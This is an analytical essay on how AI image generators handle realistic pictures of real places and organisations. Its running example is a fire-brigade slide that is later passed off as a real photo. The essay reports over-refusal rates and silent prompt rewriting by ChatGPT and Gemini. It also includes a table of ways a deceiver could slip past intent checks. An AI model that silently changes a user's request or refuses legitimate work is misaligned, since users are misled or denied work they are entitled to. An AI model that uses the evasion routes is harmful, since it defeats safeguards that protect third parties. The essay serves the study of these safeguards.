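The gap may exist because OpenAI put its likeness clause in the privacy section of its policy, next to rules on facial recognition and biometric identification. An institution such as a fire station has no privacy to protect. Anthropic put its clause under disinformation. Rules against disinformation protect the audience, for whom it makes little difference whether a false picture shows a councillor or a building. So the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI considers fake pictures of institutions acceptable.

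The system card for Images 2.0, which OpenAI published in April 2026, suggests that it does not. In the card, OpenAI counts sensitive deepfakes of "real people, places or events" as violations of its usage policies, but no clause in the current policy names places or events. OpenAI apparently did not drop such a clause after publishing the card, since its changelog for the November revision mentions nothing about likeness or deception.

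The ban on deceit could reconcile the two, since someone who posts a generated picture of a burning oil terminal as news is deceiving people. But the violation in that case is the posting, whereas OpenAI describes safeguards that stop such images from reaching users at all, before the images can deceive anyone.

OpenAI more likely applies internal rules that are more detailed than its public page. The card supports this, because it mentions an image-specific version of OpenAI's biological safety policy, which a safety model applies to every input and output of Images 2.0. OpenAI may have similar rules for places and events. The card and the public policy would then be consistent, but users couldn't tell from the public policy which pictures of their town they may request.

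OpenAI has used broader wording before. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), its guide for users of ChatGPT and the video tool Sora, prohibited content "used to defraud, scam, or mislead others" and counted hiding the use of AI as an example. That rule covered any subject, and the maker of the slide might even have broken it, because the picture did end up misleading others. OpenAI has revised its usage policy twice since the guide appeared, and the current policy has no such sentence.

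The card's word "sensitive" would exclude a realistic picture of a new bike lane, and it probably excludes the mosque visit too. If any rule covers such pictures, it is the general ban on deceit.

### OpenAI's move away from blanket refusals

In March 2025, OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. It also relaxed its rules and explained why it does not ban whole subjects. According to the news report *OpenAI peels back ChatGPT’s safeguards around image creation*, ChatGPT would now depict public figures, hateful symbols and racial features on request, after previously rejecting such prompts as too controversial or harmful.

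Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, described the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* as a shift from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise effort to prevent real-world harm. She argued partly from humility. Her team discovered uses it had never imagined after every launch, and she did not think AI lab employees should decide what other people may create.

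She also thought that people at a lab fixate on harm too easily. They find themselves asking whether better memes are worth having if someone could use them to hurt people, which means weighing a small everyday benefit against a hypothetical worst case. She worried that when a cautious rule prevents a useful picture, nobody counts the loss because nobody sees it.

This reasoning fits the fire brigade slide very well. The benefit is small, OpenAI's staff would probably not have thought of it, and if the model had refused, only the user would have known.

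Jang gave examples of how the team had applied these ideas. The model used to refuse when users asked it to make a person in a picture heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian, which implied that there was something offensive about being heavy or looking Asian. Blocking friendly pictures of mosques is much the same mistake. The team did not want to ban swastikas completely, because they also appear in educational settings, and was working on ways to recognise harmful uses. It chose stricter protections for minors.

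OpenAI set up an opt-out list for public figures so that it would not have to decide who was important enough to protect. This puts the burden on the person depicted, who has to learn of the list and ask to join it. Jang's essay does not discuss opt-outs for people who are not famous, which one reader asked about in a comment, or for institutions and places. A list would suit institutions and places badly. A fire brigade, for example, might be happy to appear in a children's book but not in a false news story, and it can't know in advance which of these an image is requested for.

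Some reaction was favourable. In a post published the same week, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that the point about lab employees particularly resonated with him. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* was more critical. It placed the change in a wider American shift in which hate speech and disinformation were gaining acceptance in the name of free speech, while AI companies faced political pressure to make their moderation "less woke". It also noted the dispute over pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli; Jang's essay did not address copyright.

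The Decoder's point about political pressure concerns OpenAI's possible motives, but Jang's reasons could be sound even if politics played a part. Jang expected people to accuse OpenAI of lowering its safety standards. She said this would not do justice to her team's research, debate and care for users. That is a fair defence of the team, but she gave no figures on how much harm the new rules prevented or allowed.

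Pictures that look like records pose a more serious difficulty, because a company that wants to prevent real-world harm instead of banning subjects has to recognise the harm when the request arrives. That may be possible when somebody asks for a degrading picture of a classmate. In the fire brigade case, however, the harm depended on a later post by someone the user had not thought of. In its Images 2.0 card, OpenAI reports a further step in the direction Jang described, from matching images against a list of categories towards judging the risk of a harmful outcome. This should help the mosque picture get past a crude filter, but it gives the model no information about where the picture will go.

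### Deceiving third parties under the behaviour specifications

Guidance on what the model itself should draw has to come mainly from its behaviour specification. OpenAI published the latest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI wrote that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, which describes the fire brigade request fairly well.

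OpenAI organised the new version around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI defines honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, so honesty in this sense doesn't cover passing off a generated picture as real. A model that draws a picture on request hasn't told its user anything false, because the user knows where the picture came from.

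Harm minimisation and care both cover the people who see the picture later. Harm minimisation includes accounting for the "foreseeable consequences" of the model's actions, and care includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected. The committee member's post was foreseeable in a general sense, because committee slides get forwarded, but no one could have predicted that particular post. If a general possibility is enough, almost every realistic picture has foreseeable bad consequences, and if specific signs are required, the fire brigade request contains hardly any.

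OpenAI also added a subsection on considering context, which explains how the model should use conversations and memories to understand what people intend. If the user had mentioned the interfaith committee earlier in the conversation, this guidance would help the model recognize that the user was honest, but the model still wouldn't know what the other members would do with the slide.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. He complained that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations all point the same way, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. His complaint was about the document in general, but it applies with some force to harmless-looking pictures, where faithfulness to the user favours drawing the scene as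 requested and concern for later viewers favours changing it. OpenAI had conceded in its *Model Spec* (2025) that model behaviour alone cannot mitigate every risk, and recirculation seems a good example of a risk it cannot fix.

Anthropic's approach is similar in structure. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) holds Claude to a high standard of honesty, but only in what it sincerely asserts. If a user asks Claude to play a character or argue the other side, its words are what Anthropic calls performative assertions. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, also accepts this category in his own code of honesty. A mock photograph or council notice for a slide is much the same, because the user and the model both know that it doesn't report anything real. The people who saw the picture in the town group were not part of that conversation, so they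 did not share the understanding that made it honest.

Whether Claude should help make something that could mislead outsiders therefore depends mostly on harm. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to take care with "artifacts" that help people do things that are legal but moderately harmful to third parties or society. Sharing a misleading picture of a fire brigade is usually legal and, at worst, moderately harmful, so this guidance fits the case better than anything in the usage policies. Claude has to judge whether the benefits, including the value of creative work, outweigh the harm. Anthropic does not tell it to refuse in such cases.

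Two careful people could follow this kind of guidance and still disagree about the slide. One might deliver the picture as requested because the benefit is real and the harm speculative, and the other might print "proposed visit" across the bottom because doing so would barely inconvenience the user. To choose between them, a model needs some idea of how likely the picture is to be shared outside the committee room, which it can judge only from the request and the surrounding conversation.

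## What a request reveals about how the picture will be used

The request for the fire brigade picture named a real town and asked for the look of a phone photo. Both are *intent signals*, details in a request, conversation or account that bear on how someone will use the output. OpenAI's Images 2.5 card describes a separate safety model trained to reason about the intent behind a prompt, and a check that examines uploaded pictures and prompts together for malicious edits. The card doesn't report how often the safety model judges intent correctly.

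### Where the signals come from

Every signal that might suggest passing off also has an innocent explanation, and a careful deceiver can avoid most of them.

| Source | Signal | Innocent explanation | How a deceiver could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A named place or organisation | The slide or leaflet is about that town | Very easily: leave the name out and put it in the post |
| Prompt | A recent date | A newsletter needs this week's date | Very easily: put the date in the post |
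| Prompt | Phone or security-camera styling | The user dislikes glossy pictures, or is planning a film scene | With some effort: ask for a clean picture and roughen it in a photo app |
| Prompt | An invented news caption or logo | A teacher wants an example for a lesson on fake news | Easily: add it later in an image editor |
| Conversation | A stated purpose that sounds bad, such as "to fool everyone" | The user is planning an April Fool for the family | Very easily: type a different purpose |
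| Conversation | A request to remove a label | The label covers the fire engine, and a caption will go underneath | Easily: crop the picture |
| Conversation | Successive edits that only add authenticity | An illustrator wants the scene to look natural | Easily: ask for everything at once, or start a new conversation |
| Product | Operator instructions to make realistic pictures without labels | The product makes props for films | With more effort: build a product with a respectable description |
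| Account | Past violations | The earlier flags were mistakes, or a family shares the account | Fairly easily: open a new account |
| Account | High volume | A museum is preparing an exhibition | With some effort: spread the work over several accounts or companies |

The date of a request may be more useful than the table suggests. The picture of the elderly couple in Paris was circulating within a day of the television report, so its maker was probably describing something in that day's news. A model that can search the web could notice that a request matches the day's news. But a newspaper illustrator would send much the same request on the same day.

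Users can easily invent a purpose for a request. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude typically can't verify what people tell it, but they argue that an unverified reason still matters. It can make a harmless interpretation more or less likely, and if it is false, part of the responsibility for any harm shifts to the person who gave it. This seems right about blame, but the town's residents are just as misled if the user lied to the model.

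Successive edits are difficult to judge because each one is trivial. A user might ask for a blurrier picture, then for less posed children, then for a timestamp in the corner, and only the sequence suggests a purpose. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) gives some evidence that models handle this badly. Models responded safely 95% to 100% of the time on average, depending on the length of the text they were given, when a harmful request appeared in it word for word, but they did much worse when they had to piece the same request together from scattered fragments. Those requests were openly harmful. A plan to mislead a town about a bike lane would presumably be harder to recognise, even if the model could see all the relevant information.

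Operator instructions come from the business that has built a product on the model. They are somewhat harder to fake than a user's message, since the operator needs a developer account and the model's provider knows who pays for it. The model has less information than the provider. OpenAI points out in its April 2025 Model Spec that a model reached through its developer interface can't determine whether there is any user apart from the developer. The model therefore can't check an instruction like "our users are film students" any more easily than a user's own claim to be one.

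### How well models infer intent

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, includes a scheme that grades user intent as definitely benign, unclear or definitely malicious. The unclear level covers requests that may appear benign but have malicious uses. Almost any request for a realistic picture of a real place would fit there, so the scheme does little to separate the fire brigade slide from the airport agent.

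People also find intent hard to judge. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to read 1,275 deliberately difficult prompts, write down what each user wanted and decide whether the prompt was harmful. On prompts judged by more than one person, agreement on harmfulness was 0.55, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then trained safety classifiers to state the user's intent before classifying the prompt. The best one averaged 0.836 on five benchmarks, on a score that combines how many harmful prompts a classifier catches with how many of its flags are right. GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 0.815. Making intent explicit seems to help a little, but some of the weaker classifiers' errors came from accepting a prompt's cover story.

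Wording can also affect whether a model answers safely. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks, then reworded the ambiguous versions without changing their meaning. On average, the 20 models they tested gave safe answers to every wording in 53% of cases, unsafe answers to every wording in 21%, and a mix of the two in 25%.

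Models give more of the information users need when users explain their purpose. For *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) collected 398 questions that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. They measured what share of the user's legitimate information needs each of 14 models met. The models met between 10.5% and 37.6% of these needs when given only the question, and between 25.1% and 72.1% when the same message stated the purpose. When simulated users explained themselves over several turns, the range was 37.0% to 75.2%. But the share of conversations that included a harmful answer also rose, by between 4.3 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55.6 for Qwen3-Next-80B.

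The researchers designed all of those conversations so that the stated purpose was true. The experiment therefore shows that an explanation changes what models do, but it doesn't test whether they can recognise a false one. Someone with bad intentions could send the same explanation word for word.

The closest research is on pictures that people had already posted. Skoularikis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Humor, Art, or Misinformation?*, gathered 9,576 posts with AI-generated images from X and Reddit and trained classifiers to sort them into humour or satire, art, and misinformation. The best classifier was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, but it recognised only 13.56% of the satire from X, of which the test had few examples. The same type of classifier scored 62.9% with only the image and 65.4% with only the post's text.

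A model that is about to draw a picture has no post to read, so it lacks the more useful of the two clues. The labels for humour and misinformation on X came from Community Notes, where users add context to other people's posts. They therefore reflect how readers judged a post, which may differ from what its maker intended. If the airport picture had been in the collection, its label would have depended on whether the readers who wrote notes took "Irony in a pic" as a joke.

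In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) concluded that designers should put less effort into reading intent and more into well-made refusals. They gave 480 participants benign or malicious motives for asking a question and had them rate the replies. The motive had a negligible effect on the ratings, while the type of reply had a large one. The advice is reasonable for keeping users satisfied, but the ratings can't show which replies protect other people, because participants preferred full compliance even when their assigned motive was malicious.

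### Why most flagged requests would be innocent

Even a detector much better than these would probably flag mostly innocent requests, because few requests are likely to be for pictures meant to be passed off as real. Suppose 1 in 10,000 are, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Among a million requests, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 for such pictures and wrongly flag 9,999 others. Fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

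OpenAI reportedly generates 4 billion images a week. Assuming one request per image, the detector would flag about 40 million innocent requests a week. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented and may well be too high. If the true share were one in a million, the detector would flag about 11,000 innocent requests for each one it flagged correctly.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, gives the general formula, which he applies to tools that predict whether American defendants will commit violence before trial. Let π be the base rate, the share of all cases that are true ones. Let LR be the likelihood ratio, which is the share of true cases that the detector flags divided by the share of innocent ones that it flags. Then

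share of flags that are right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 / LR))

In the example, π is 0.0001 and LR is 0.90 / 0.01, or 90. For half of the flags to be right, LR would have to reach (1 − π) / π, which is 9,999. To reach that while still catching 90% of the true cases, a detector could flag only about one innocent request in 11,000.

Detectors of other rare behaviour have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on tools for detecting when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One scored 0.879 at ranking attacks above normal activity, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when attacks made up 2% of cases, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The mix of innocent cases mattered as much as the rarity of attacks, because several detectors flagged innocent activity more often when it resembled an attack.

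This matters for pictures because the rate of wrong flags can average 1% overall and still be much higher for some people. A detector for pictures likely to be passed off as real will almost never flag someone who wants a cartoon dragon, but it might regularly flag the volunteer with the slide, the film student and the teacher preparing a lesson on fake news.

### What a question or a second signal changes

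The model could ask each flagged user what the picture is for, and keep the flag only if the answer isn't plausible. Or it could keep the flag only if a second signal is present. The table continues the example with assumed success rates.

| What the system does | True cases flagged, of 100 | Innocent requests flagged, of 999,900 | Innocent requests per true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the detector alone | 90 | 9,999 | 111 |
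| Asks a question, which 95% of innocent users and 50% of deceivers answer plausibly | 45 | 500 | 11 |
| Asks a question, which 95% of both groups answer plausibly | 4 or 5 | 500 | 111 |
| Requires a second, independent signal that is equally strong | 81 | 100 | 1.2 |
| Requires a second signal that 90% of flagged deceivers and 20% of flagged innocent users show | 81 | 2,000 | 25 |

Asking how a picture will be used helps catch deceivers only to the extent that their answers are less convincing than other people's. At first the question will catch some deceivers and make others give up, but once they learn which answers work, it will catch almost nobody. It could still be useful with honest users, because an answer such as "a slide proposing a visit" gives the model a caption to put on the picture. Language models may need encouragement to ask, because according to *Knowing but Not Showing*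 (2026), they recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask for clarification.

Two signals seem almost to solve the problem only if they are independent, which is unlikely in real requests. People who name their own town often want the look of a phone photo too, since both suit a picture of an ordinary local event. Most of the improvement disappears in the last row, which includes this overlap.

Requiring more signals also lets more deceivers through. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which false alarms fall very quickly as a system demands more matching attributes, but beyond a certain point the system also starts to miss true cases.

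A company could also run the detector only where deception is more common or more harmful. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends this for defences against fraud, and gives the example of a callback before a large bank transfer, where more false alarms may be justified. For pictures, the company might check only realistic scenes of real places and organisations. Deceptive requests would then make up a larger share of those it checks. But with fantasy scenes such as dragons excluded, the remaining innocent requests would be the ones that most resemble deceptive ones.

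### Account history and privacy

An account's history is an attractive second signal because it takes longer to fake than a sentence in a prompt. The 2025 Model Spec already tells models to consider "user history if available" when they interpret instructions, though the purpose is to understand what users want. OpenAI goes further to prevent biological misuse of its image models. It uses automated systems and human reviewers to examine conversations afterwards, and it sometimes suspends accounts when misuse continues.

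The same scrutiny is harder to justify for pictures of firefighters. At the assumed rates, a reviewer who checked the history behind every flag would read the conversations of 111 innocent people to find one deceiver. People discuss their illnesses, debts and marriages with assistants, and none of that would help the reviewer decide whether a picture was for a slide. Askell and colleagues include privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh against others, such as protection from harm.

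Relying on a person's history can also be unfair. Pollanen uses a simplified model which assumes that when the authorities watch one group more closely, its innocent members collect more recorded "risk factors". He proves that flags based on those factors are then less often right for that group, even if its members offend no more than anyone else. In one example, a flag was six times as likely to be right for the less-watched group.

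A crude image filter that reacts to the word "mosque" could wrongly block requests from a volunteer who makes a mosque's newsletter, while allowing similar requests from a church volunteer. If the system counts those blocks as part of a user's past conduct, it will treat the mosque volunteer as more suspicious than the church volunteer.

Some uses of history are less intrusive. A company could count only violations that a person has confirmed, or record how many realistic pictures of one subject an account makes, without anyone reading the conversations. With a count of pictures, the company might spot a content farm that makes forty invented camp scenes in a week, but it would learn nothing about someone who makes a single picture.

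### The two routes to passing off

Even perfect knowledge of the user's intentions would not have prevented the confusion over the fire brigade, because the false claim came from somebody else. Let *m* be the chance that the person who requests a picture presents it as real. Let *r* be the chance that someone else does so later, if the requester has not. Then

chance of passing off = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *r*

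If *m* is 1 in 10,000, as before, and *r* is 1 in 1,000, about 11 pictures in every 10,000 are passed off as real, 10 of them by someone other than the requester. A system that identified every dishonest requester, with no false alarms, would prevent one case in 11. If *r* were only 1 in 100,000, the same system would prevent about 10 cases in 11. How much a company should invest in reading intent therefore depends heavily on *r*, which nobody knows. The Paris picture suggests that people other than the requester do pass pictures off as real, since the person who called it a photo of the couple probably didn't make it, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

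Features of the picture itself affect both parts of the formula. Realism and a real setting lead strangers to share a picture as a record, and a deceiver needs them too. A watercolour isn't realistic enough for either use.

These features are also harder to disguise than a motive. Users can claim any purpose, but someone who needs a convincing snapshot still has to obtain one, and a hosted system can examine the picture before delivering it. The system can also change the picture, though it has little influence over what the user wants.

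The case for relying on these features is still mostly an argument, because none of the experiments described here followed generated pictures from request to later use. Skoularikis and colleagues also found that a picture's appearance alone was only a moderate guide to how people had presented it, which suggests these features are of limited use. Realism and a real setting show which pictures people could pass off as real. Most such pictures will never mislead anyone, so a model that refused them all would make far more mistakes than the detector in the example.

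In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the response that would be best for all of them, because its answer works more like a policy than a single decision. If 1,000 people asked for the fire brigade picture, nearly all of them would probably be honest. But the exercise as described considers what the senders intend. To cover the second route, Claude would also have to imagine what happens to the 1,000 pictures, some of which will be in slides that a colleague forwards.

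## How a system checks a request and what it can return

Suppose the volunteer types the fire brigade request into ChatGPT and attaches a photo of the local fire station so that the building and the engine look right. OpenAI has published enough about its safety stack for an outsider to trace how it would handle the request. It would probably not stop this picture, even if every part worked as OpenAI intends.

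### One request through OpenAI's safety stack

A chat model reads the message first. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator added to ChatGPT that March, calls this model the first line of defence because it can decline to start the image tool. It can also take the earlier conversation into account, for example if the volunteer mentioned the interfaith committee ten minutes before. OpenAI's system cards for later image models start their lists of safeguards with the next check, but in ChatGPT some model presumably still has to read the message and call the tool.

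The system then checks the prompt against policy before it starts drawing. For Images 2.0, OpenAI used text classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as allowed and forbidden. For Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI describes checks by large language models. These checks might be less likely to block a request merely because it mentions a mosque.

Another check covers everything that goes into the image tool, including the photo of the station. A model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model does this, and it blocks generation if any of the text or pictures break a rule. Images 2.5 added joint analysis of uploaded pictures and prompts, which is useful because a harmless picture and a harmless prompt can combine into a malicious edit. For example, a photo of a fire station and the words "add smoke and flames" together produce a picture of the town's fire station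 burning down. The volunteer's photo and prompt together only produce a picture of a friendly visit.

A photo with children in it might have caused more trouble. At the launch of its 2025 generator, OpenAI did not let people edit realistic pictures of children, though they could ask for new ones. Under that rule, the volunteer could have requested a new picture of children trying on helmets, but could not have uploaded a snapshot from last year's open day and moved the children to the mosque.

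Then the model draws the picture. In thinking mode, Images 2.0 can search the web and plan the scene first, and OpenAI has trained it to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable picture. This is a *safe completion*, a response that serves the acceptable part of a request in a safer form instead of refusing it. Finally, the safety reasoning model examines the finished picture, and the user sees it only if it passes.

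These checks all compare something with a policy, and no policy clearly forbids a picture of a fire crew visiting a mosque, so they have no violation to detect. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit in the 2025 addendum, noting that people may use pictures to bully someone in ways that only the victim would recognise. Even the person who requested the fire crew picture doesn't know that it will mislead anyone.

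OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for the model that covers safeguards, safety evaluations and provenance. The Images 2.0 card is more informative about how each layer performs than the Images 2.5 card, which combines them.

### What the Images 2.0 tests measured

To test Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. A grading model judged each result ten times, and OpenAI counted a picture as a violation if the consensus of those judgements was that it broke the rules. OpenAI then checked how many violations the prompt layer and the image layer would each have caught.

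| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations the prompt layer caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violations the image layer caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violations at least one layer caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations both layers missed | 27 images | 58 images |

The total for thinking mode is larger because the first run produced so few violations that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to get a more accurate figure.

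In instant mode, the image layer alone would have missed 87 violations, and adding the prompt layer reduced that to 27. If the layers' mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss about 2.9% of violations in instant mode and 12.1% in thinking mode. The actual rates, 3.9% and 12.5%, are not much higher, so checking the request and checking the resulting picture seem to be nearly independent tests, at least for openly forbidden content.

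Thinking mode produces far fewer violations, so its lower catch rate doesn't make it less safe. Perhaps it redirects the most blatant requests, leaving violations from prompts that look more innocent. It may also introduce problems of its own when it plans a scene. The prompt layer recognised fewer than half of the remaining prompts. If they do look more innocent, that is a bad sign for pictures like the fire brigade's.

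The 96.1% and the 87.5% are both shares of the images that broke OpenAI's policy, so neither measures how the system handles innocuous-looking pictures that break no rule. In the wider count of safe outputs, a convincing snapshot of the firefighters would have counted as a success, and so would a watercolour of the same scene, although the watercolour would be much harder to pass off as real. OpenAI used the same kind of adversarial prompts for Images 2.5 and also reports those results by policy area.

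The tests also included no ordinary requests, so they didn't measure how often a system wrongly blocks one. A system that refused every request would have scored 100% for safe outputs.

OpenAI's 2025 addendum is more useful here because OpenAI scored both kinds of error. On requests from outside testers, the prompt and output checks scored 0.955 for avoiding unsafe pictures and 0.941 for not refusing acceptable requests. When OpenAI also let the chat model refuse, the safety score rose to 0.971, but the score for not refusing acceptable requests fell to 0.856. For violent, abusive and hateful imagery, which is probably the tested category closest to a request about a religious group, the latter score fell from 0.917 to 0.795.

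These testers were trying to get around the safeguards. OpenAI found much less over-refusal on prompts that reflected real use, where the chat model's refusals lowered the score for accepting legitimate requests only from 0.996 to 0.993 and raised the safety score from 0.929 to 0.932. In the harder tests, however, the chat model caused many of the false blocks, even though it is in the best position to understand a request. Newer chat models may have better judgement, but the 2026 cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 have no comparable figures.

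### Six possible responses

A model that can talk to the user and change the picture has at least six possible outcomes, compared with two for a check that can only block the picture or let it through.

| Response | Example output for the fire brigade request |
|---|---|
| Comply | The phone-style snapshot, with the town's engine outside the local mosque |
| Comply with a visible mark | The same snapshot, with "Illustration, not a photo" along the bottom |
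| Ask about use | "Where will people see this? If it's for a proposal, I can add a caption that says so." |
| Generalise the named referent | A realistic visit by an unnamed brigade to an invented mosque, with the message "I left out your town so that nobody takes this for a real visit." |
| Change to an evidently drawn style | A watercolour of the town's engine and mosque, with the message "I painted this because people could mistake a snapshot for a real visit." |
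| Refuse with a reason | No picture, and the message "People could believe that a realistic photo of your local crew shows a real visit, so I won't make one. I can draw the scene instead." |

If the model complies fully, the volunteer gets a slide showing a town the committee will recognise as its own, and the model treats the mosque as it would a church. Full compliance does nothing about the later post in the town group, but the model can still suggest a caption such as "proposed visit", which may be all an honest user needs.

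A visible mark keeps the realism and the local detail, and it can inform people who never saw the conversation. The label "AI-generated" explains how the picture was made, but not whether the visit happened. "Proposed visit" would clear that up for people in the town group, but the model can use it only if the context makes clear that the visit is a proposal. That label would be false if the crew did visit last spring and nobody took a photo. "Illustration, not a photo" is true either way, but less informative.

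Any printed mark spoils the picture for some purposes, such as a film prop. Users can also crop the mark out or ask the model to remove it. According to OpenAI, Images 2.5 follows editing instructions more reliably over several turns, so it will probably remove the mark unless it declines the request.

If the model asks how a picture will be used, it can still choose any other response afterward. Asking helps most when the answer can improve the picture, as when the volunteer mentions a slide and the model offers a label for it. It is a weak test of honesty, and even an honest volunteer can't guarantee how the rest of the committee will use the picture. OpenAI says one of its Images 2.6 models can make a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds, so answering the question may take longer than generating the image. If a program sends the request, there may be nobody to answer. The model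 could send a draft along with its question, but the user would then already have a usable picture.

A realistic picture of a generic brigade shows the committee what a visit might look like without depicting the real one, but someone can still add the town's name in a caption. People could also pass the picture off as real in more places, because it could show almost any town. Residents would have fewer details to check. The illegible patch on the airport agent's shoulder was a useful clue, and plain jackets would have no such patch. An invented name on the engine might work better than a blank door, because it would contradict a caption about a real town.

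A watercolour can keep the real engine and the real mosque, and it still looks painted after someone crops or screenshots it. Of the six responses, it probably best combines local detail with protection against recirculation. OpenAI already treats style as relevant to harm. In the 2025 addendum, it generally allows violence in artistic or fictional contexts but tries to prevent photorealistic graphic violence in certain contexts.

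A system can also check fairly well whether a picture looks real. For child safety, OpenAI built a classifier that detects photorealistic people in uploaded images. In a test, it flagged 99% of the images that contained them, and about 90% of its flags were correct. Scenes without people might be harder to check.

A watercolour may not serve a user who asked for a phone photo. It is no use to a teacher preparing a lesson on spotting fakes, and not much use to someone who wants to see how a new sign would look on the station. A determined deceiver can upload the watercolour to another generator and ask for a realistic version. Drawings can also mislead without looking like photographs. People accept courtroom sketches as records of real hearings, so a drawing with a news-style caption might convince some readers that an event took place.

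A refusal only guarantees that this system won't make this picture. The volunteer may do without it or go to another generator, possibly an open-weight model that adds no label at all. A good explanation makes the refusal less harmful. If the volunteer reads only that the request breaks the system's rules, they may conclude that the problem is the mosque. If they read that people could think a realistic picture of the local crew shows a real visit, they can understand the risk and ask for a drawing.

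### Changing the picture without telling the user

Generalising the referent and changing the style both give users something other than what they requested. The change of style is obvious, but users can easily miss the change of referent. Suppose the model replaces the local mosque with an invented one without telling the volunteer who asked for the picture. The volunteer, who doesn't know the building well, tells the committee that this is the mosque on Station Road. The imam, who sits on the committee, can see that it is not. The model has caused a small deception, and the volunteer takes the blame.

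ChatGPT once silently changed users' requests for pictures. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), about an earlier image model, says that ChatGPT rewrote prompts partly to get better pictures and partly to enforce OpenAI's rules. It removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT's instructions were to "silently modify" descriptions that named or hinted at real people.

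In tests of the safeguards with 500 prompts that hinted at someone famous, such as "a famous pop star", only 0.7% produced a public figure, The Decoder reports. The chat model and the output check together rejected about 63% of the prompts, and more than a third produced pictures without a famous person. But OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting a prompt could change its meaning, and early versions sometimes added people nobody had asked for.

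Google had a much more public failure in February 2024. A user of X asked Gemini for a German soldier from 1943 and posted the four soldiers it returned. According to the user's description in The Star's *Google rows back AI-image tool after WWII gaffe*, one was white, one was black and two were women of colour. Two days later, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, described two faults in the feature. Google had tuned it to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may well want one, but the tuning did not allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing some harmless prompts. Raghavan said users who specify a kind of person or a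 historical setting should get an accurate picture.

Raghavan rightly treated this as a failure of accuracy, but telling users about the adjustment would also have helped. They would have known why the soldiers looked as they did and could have asked for something else. The mistake came to light quickly because many people know roughly what the German army looked like, but hardly anyone outside the town would notice the wrong badge on a fire engine.

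OpenAI later tested its own models for this kind of error, using prompts such as "the founding fathers". The people pictured matched expectations 97% of the time with the 2025 generator and 92% with DALL·E 3. OpenAI also expects the model to comply when users specify such attributes, even when the result is historically inaccurate.

Companies still have good reason to change requests, because this can work better than blocking them. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two image models with prompts designed to get around their safeguards. Google's Nano Banana Pro gave safe results in 54% of cases, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 in about 20%. The project's website, XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, says Google's model uses "implicit sanitization", which means changing prompts to produce safer pictures, while ByteDance's either blocks a request or lets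 something harmful through. Two models are too few to show that this difference explains the results. OpenAI also credits redirecting requests for the low number of violations in thinking mode, but its card doesn't report how often the model tells users about the change.

A model that returns a different picture from the one requested, without saying so, misleads the user about what it has done. The Model Spec's definition of honesty covers this. It doesn't cover passing an illustration off as real, and drawing an imaginary visit on request deceives nobody in the conversation.

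Silent changes also hide false blocks. People notice refusals and complain about them, and the company can count them, but the company counts a quietly weakened picture as a success, and the user often sees it as one. If a model removed local details more often from pictures of mosques than from pictures of churches, the people affected might never find out.

One argument for not telling the user about a change is that an explanation helps deceivers work around it. This may be a good reason not to explain exactly what was dangerous about a diagram of a toxin, but it is much less convincing for a changed badge on a fire engine. Someone who wants to fool a town's residents with a picture of their real engine will look closely at the badge and see that it is wrong, but an honest volunteer in a hurry may not. Saying nothing would therefore mostly hide the change from people with no bad intentions.

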